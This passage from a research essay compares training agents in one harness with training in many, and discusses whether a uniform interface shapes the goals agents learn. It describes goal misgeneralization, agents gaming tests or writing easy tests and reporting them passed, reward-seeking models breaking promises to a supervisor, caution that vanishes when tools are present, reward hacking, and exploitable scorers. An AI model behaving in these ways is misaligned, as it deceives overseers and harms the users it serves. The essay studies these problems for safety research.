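| Training | Home | Held-out harnesses | Claude Code |
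|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.82 | 48.12 | 46.02 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.63 | 58.60 | 49.62 |

Let *p* be the share of use in the home harness, *c* the points that varied training costs there, and *g* the points it gains elsewhere. Training in one harness gives the higher average score if

*p* · *c* > (1 − *p*) · *g*

which is the same as

*p* > *g* / (*g* + *c*)

Varied training lowers the score in the home harness by 59.82 − 59.63 = 0.19 points. It raises the score by 10.48 points in harnesses like the held-out ones and by 3.60 points in Claude Code. If all use outside the home harness is in harnesses like the held-out ones, varied training gives the higher average score until the home harness's share of use reaches 10.48 / 10.67, or about 98%. If that outside use is all in Claude Code, the break-even share is 3.60 / 3.79, or about 95%. Varied training is therefore the better choice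 for a developer who expects at least one task in ten to run outside the home harness.

This conclusion depends heavily on the tiny cost at home, which may be noise. On 200 tasks, 0.19 points is less than half a task. If the true cost is zero, or if varied training actually helps at home, training in one harness never wins. If the cost is a few points, one harness becomes much more attractive:

| Cost at home (points) | Break-even share, rest in held-out harnesses | Break-even share, rest in Claude Code |
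|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (measured) | 98% | 95% |
| 1 | 91% | 78% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% |
| 3.6 | 74% | 50% |

Other experiments also suggest that training with varied interfaces sacrifices little performance. In *OpenForgeRL*, the model trained in three harnesses scored 2.5 points higher in ZeroClaw than the one trained only there. The mixed model in *ClawGym II* matched or slightly outperformed its single-harness counterparts, but this is not fully independent support, since Song and Bai led both that paper and *Harness Scaling*. The model that Liu and colleagues trained on seven versions of its tools lost almost no performance on the original ones. *Agent Lightning v1.0* neither supports nor contradicts these results, because its developers trained their coding model in one harness and did not test it in another. That model improved from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

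The gain in other harnesses is uncertain too. The evidence comes from one benchmark and one model family, and the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, is small by current standards. A frontier model may already handle unfamiliar harnesses well enough that variety adds little. The comparison is also with training in the base harness alone, and for the 4B model, training in a better single harness removed most of the advantage in Claude Code. Variety does not guarantee improvement either. After Le and colleagues trained a model in four harnesses, its success in a fifth did not measurably change.

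The share of use at home is also hard to predict. Products change, so even an agent that runs only in its developer's own product will gradually face an interface different from the one it was trained on, unless the developer keeps retraining it. A share of 95% is hardly realistic for developers who release a model's weights, since they don't control where people run it.

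## Whether a uniform interface affects the goals agents learn

An agent that fails in an unfamiliar harness may lack the skill to work there, or it may be as capable as ever but pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. Both failures get the same pass@1 score. The difference matters because an agent that lacks the skill mostly wastes time, while a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do real damage.

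*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the goal that developers or users give the model poorly represents what they want.

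### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agents still ran skillfully to the right end and usually ignored the coin. They missed it almost as often as an agent that couldn't see it would have.

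A generator built the levels, so their layouts varied widely. The agents learned to cope with new levels but not to look for the coin, because its position never changed. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. Partial variation doesn't always work so well. In a maze game with cheese in or near the upper right corner, agents kept relying on the location until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

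Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let τ be the agent's behavior in the new setting. They compare *p*_agent(τ), the probability of this behavior averaged over the goals an agent might be pursuing, with *p*_device(τ), its probability averaged over policies that nobody optimized for any goal. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

*p*_agent(τ) > *p*_device(τ)

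These probabilities were calculated for a small grid world. Nobody can list the possible goals of a language-model agent this way, so researchers have to infer its goals from well-chosen tests.

### An equivalent for interfaces

A fixed interface feature can play the same role as the right-hand wall only if it accompanies success throughout training and the agent can pursue it for its own sake. Most features don't meet both conditions. For example, an agent that depends on the tool name `events_insert` fails where the tool has another name.

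Signs of success are better candidates for learned goals. If every booking in training returned "Event created", the agent could have learned to pursue the message instead of the event. Given access to both a practice calendar and the real one, it might book the standup in the practice calendar, receive the same message and stop. The training reward would not have revealed this, because it can't distinguish between policies that behave identically in the training harness.

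Varying the harness helps agents learn the intended goal only if it breaks the correlation between the intended result and a proxy for it. The 243 harnesses that Bai and colleagues built differ in five components but do not change the scoring, so an agent could train in all of them and still learn to pursue whatever the scorer checks.

An interface could also affect when an agent acts on what it has learned. A model might protect private data in a conversation but mishandle the same data when it calls tools. This differs somewhat from the CoinRun problem, because the agent's restraint can fail in some settings without the agent having a rival goal.

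### An agent that aims at a passing test report

Suppose that every environment in a coding agent's training ran a set of software tests and rewarded a report without failures. The agent might have learned to repair software, or it might have learned to produce clean reports. These hypothetical tests, all in the same unfamiliar harness, would help to tell a wrong aim from a loss of skill:

| Situation | Agent that has lost skill | Agent that aims at a clean report |
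|---|---|---|
| The tests are correct | Often fails to repair the bug | Usually repairs it |
| One test contradicts a clear request from the user | Often satisfies neither | Satisfies the test and ignores the request |
| There are no tests | Struggles as before | Stops early, or writes an easy test and reports that it passed |

If an agent repairs bugs when the tests are correct but follows a test that contradicts the user's request, lack of skill can't explain the choice. The request must be clear, though, because in many projects the tests are the best statement of what the users want, and an agent is right to follow them.

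Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a related test on real models. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied "reward-seeking", the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure is

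gap = (promises broken when the grader rewards completion) − (promises broken when the grader rewards honesty)

The rates were 87% and 9% for a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, taken from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They were 40% and 24% for an earlier checkpoint, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Both copies could complete the task, so the difference reflects what the model was trying to achieve. On 14 other coding evaluations, later checkpoints also sided with the grader more often on neutral matters of style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use.

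This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change a model's aims while its scores keep rising, but the experiment didn't vary interfaces, so it isn't evidence about their effect. Højmark and colleagues doubt that broader training data would be enough to remove reward-seeking, because an agent that aims at the grader's approval would work out what each new grader rewards and score well in every environment. Broader data would be more useful against an agent that aims at clean test reports, which would reveal that aim in environments without them.

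They also point out that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might try to please the user in ordinary chat but think about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training environments. If so, a familiar harness could itself trigger reward-seeking.

### Caution that depends on the chat format

Suppose a developer teaches a model caution only in conversations, then gives it tools. The model declines to describe how to obtain a patient's records, but retrieves them when a tool is available. If its caution depends on the format, the model will use the tools competently, be able to explain why the request is improper, and refuse the same request in chat. A model that had merely lost skill would also make mistakes with harmless requests, or fail to recognize what the tool does.

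Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, come close to this test. They wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched versions with and without tools. For each of five open models, they measured how often a request that the model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools |
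|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low figure on harmful requests doesn't show good judgment. A model that is bad at using tools can look cautious, which is another reason to measure skill and goals separately.

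Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt brought back some of the missing caution. Gemma's share of unsafe calls fell from 25% under a neutral prompt to 3%, and Qwen's from 63% to 39%. The models could evidently recognize many of these requests as harmful but didn't always act on that. Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring the signal prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

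This comparison is weakened because the versions with tools also name specific tools, so the wording changes along with the format. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) avoids this problem by looking at words and actions in the same run. In 17,420 runs with six frontier models, every model sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message, including 219 times under system prompts that stressed safety. But the study counts any call to a tool with sensitive data as forbidden and judges the text only after the calls have ended, so in some of these runs the model may have looked at the data and then decided not to pass it on.

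Other evidence suggests that caution learned in chat can carry over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that harmful tool use fell in three models after they were trained to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. It fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from a single training run, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to every model.

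### Safety training after reward hacking

Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, is closer to how companies train their models. The study began with models that had learned in reinforcement learning to hack rewards, that is, to earn them without doing the intended work. Their behavior had also become worse in other ways. Anthropic then gave them standard safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned behavior fell to zero in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic ones.

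This pattern is consistent with caution that depends on the format of the task, and it is hard to explain as a loss of skill. But 70% is the highest figure across the evaluations. Chat and agentic tasks also differ in subject, length and what the model can do, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the interface.

Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments isolate the effect of format better. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Training on insecure code alone can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, but with the mixture, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When a system prompt told the models to answer the same questions as a Python string, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% for models whose training data was 20% insecure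 code. Only the requested format resembled the insecure code in the training data.

Further training can remove most of the misalignment. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good chat gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. All these models learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning might produce a weaker or stronger link between format and behavior.

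In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest how such links arise. Developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behavior. Each collection tends to have its own style, and the model can learn to connect that style with the behavior. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It had the sum right, but something about the question had triggered its habit of correcting people. If all of a model's safety examples are chats and all of its tool examples reward finishing the task, the model could learn in the same way to associate caution with chats.

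### Safety scores in different harnesses

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) disputes that a model's answers to hypothetical scenarios predict what it will do as an agent. A questionnaire gives the model a short description that highlights the moral problem, and often a list of answers. An agent has to find the relevant facts among emails, files and tool results, come up with its own actions, and adapt to what happens. Its harness also supplies memory and shapes its planning.

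They extend the argument to training. Safety training on chat answers relies on good behavior carrying over to a harness, and training in one harness relies on it carrying over to the others in which people run the model. They regard both kinds of transfer as unproven. They base this argument on existing studies and concede that the evidence is preliminary.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found a smaller effect than this argument might suggest. In a preregistered study with 60,112 scored evaluations, six models answered questions about bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, both directly and through three harnesses. Two harnesses changed the average safety score by less than two points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, but it divided each question among several copies of the model and usually lost the answer options, so part of the drop comes from the change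 to the question.

The averages don't show how much the effect varied between models. On sycophancy, the harness that divided the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The models were also still answering questions, the kind of test that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticize. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested actions instead and found that attacks on one model succeeded in 40.0% to 48.6% of cases, depending on which of three agent frameworks it ran in.

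These studies show that a model's caution in one format may not hold in another. But they test already trained models in different formats, and most don't control how uniform the interface was during training.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how uniform the interface was in training and then measured the goals that agents learned, so the claim that uniform interfaces lead to wrong goals is an inference. Support for it comes from CoinRun, which showed that a constant feature can displace the intended goal, and from the studies of chat and tools, which showed that behavior can depend on format.

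In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training history shapes goals by training 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Most learned to seek one object and then another. The agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects, and the preferences they learned early persisted after later training. When the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents came to value that feature more and the new feature less.

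By analogy, if the same cue signals success at every stage of training, pursuing that cue could become a stronger goal and keep the agent from learning better ones. Adding variety late in training might not undo this. But these agents were small networks that saw images of mazes, while a language model already has a rich understanding of what people want from it.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. One group would always see the same harness and the same sign of success, while the other would see many of each. Both groups would then work in a harness neither had seen, on some tasks where the usual sign agrees with the user's request and some where it doesn't. If the uniform group did worse on both kinds of task, it would have lost skill. If it did as well as the other group when the sign and request agreed, but followed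 the sign more often when they conflicted, uniformity would have changed its goal. Varying the harness and the sign separately would show which of them mattered.

### Flaws in shared environments

Reusing environments carries a more concrete risk, which doesn't depend on the interface. If an environment's scorer accepts bad work, every model trained in that environment can learn the same shortcut. Hubs make this more likely because they make reuse easy.

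Suppose that ten developers each build an environment for the same kind of task and train a model in it, and that each environment has an independent 20% chance of containing a serious scoring error. On average, two of the ten models train in a flawed environment. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, but the chance that all ten do is only about one in ten million. If the developers instead share one environment with the same 20% chance of an error, the average is still two, but there is an 80% chance that none of the models are affected and a 20% chance that all ten are. If all ten are affected, using one model to check another's work would offer little protection, since both may have learned to accept the same shortcut.

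Scoring errors are common enough for this to matter. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write incorrect solutions to 49 software tasks, and 22.4% of the tasks accepted at least one. With a stronger model writing the solutions, the average was 57.8%. Rajan also examined 873 attempts used to train an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, but another model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong.

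The effect of such errors on a model is less clear. Rajan makes no claim about training effects, and cites a preregistered experiment in which weak tests changed performance on new tasks by only 0.20 points. But that experiment measured ability, and a model can become less trustworthy without becoming less able. The Anthropic study is the main reason for concern, because its models' misbehavior spread beyond the coding environments where they had learned to cheat.

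One team's repairs to a shared environment can benefit everyone who uses it, as with cleaned datasets. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single training run, and some of the flaws were in popular open environments. Outsiders do not inspect private environments in this way.

Repairs need checking too. In Rajan's audit, a language model wrote new tests to close gaps, and 61.9% of those tests also rejected the correct solution. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports exploitable scoring in 22% of 1,860 terminal tasks and recommends a new search after every repair, because closing one gap can leave others open. A repair also reaches only the developers who install the new version, and it doesn't change models that have already trained on the old one.
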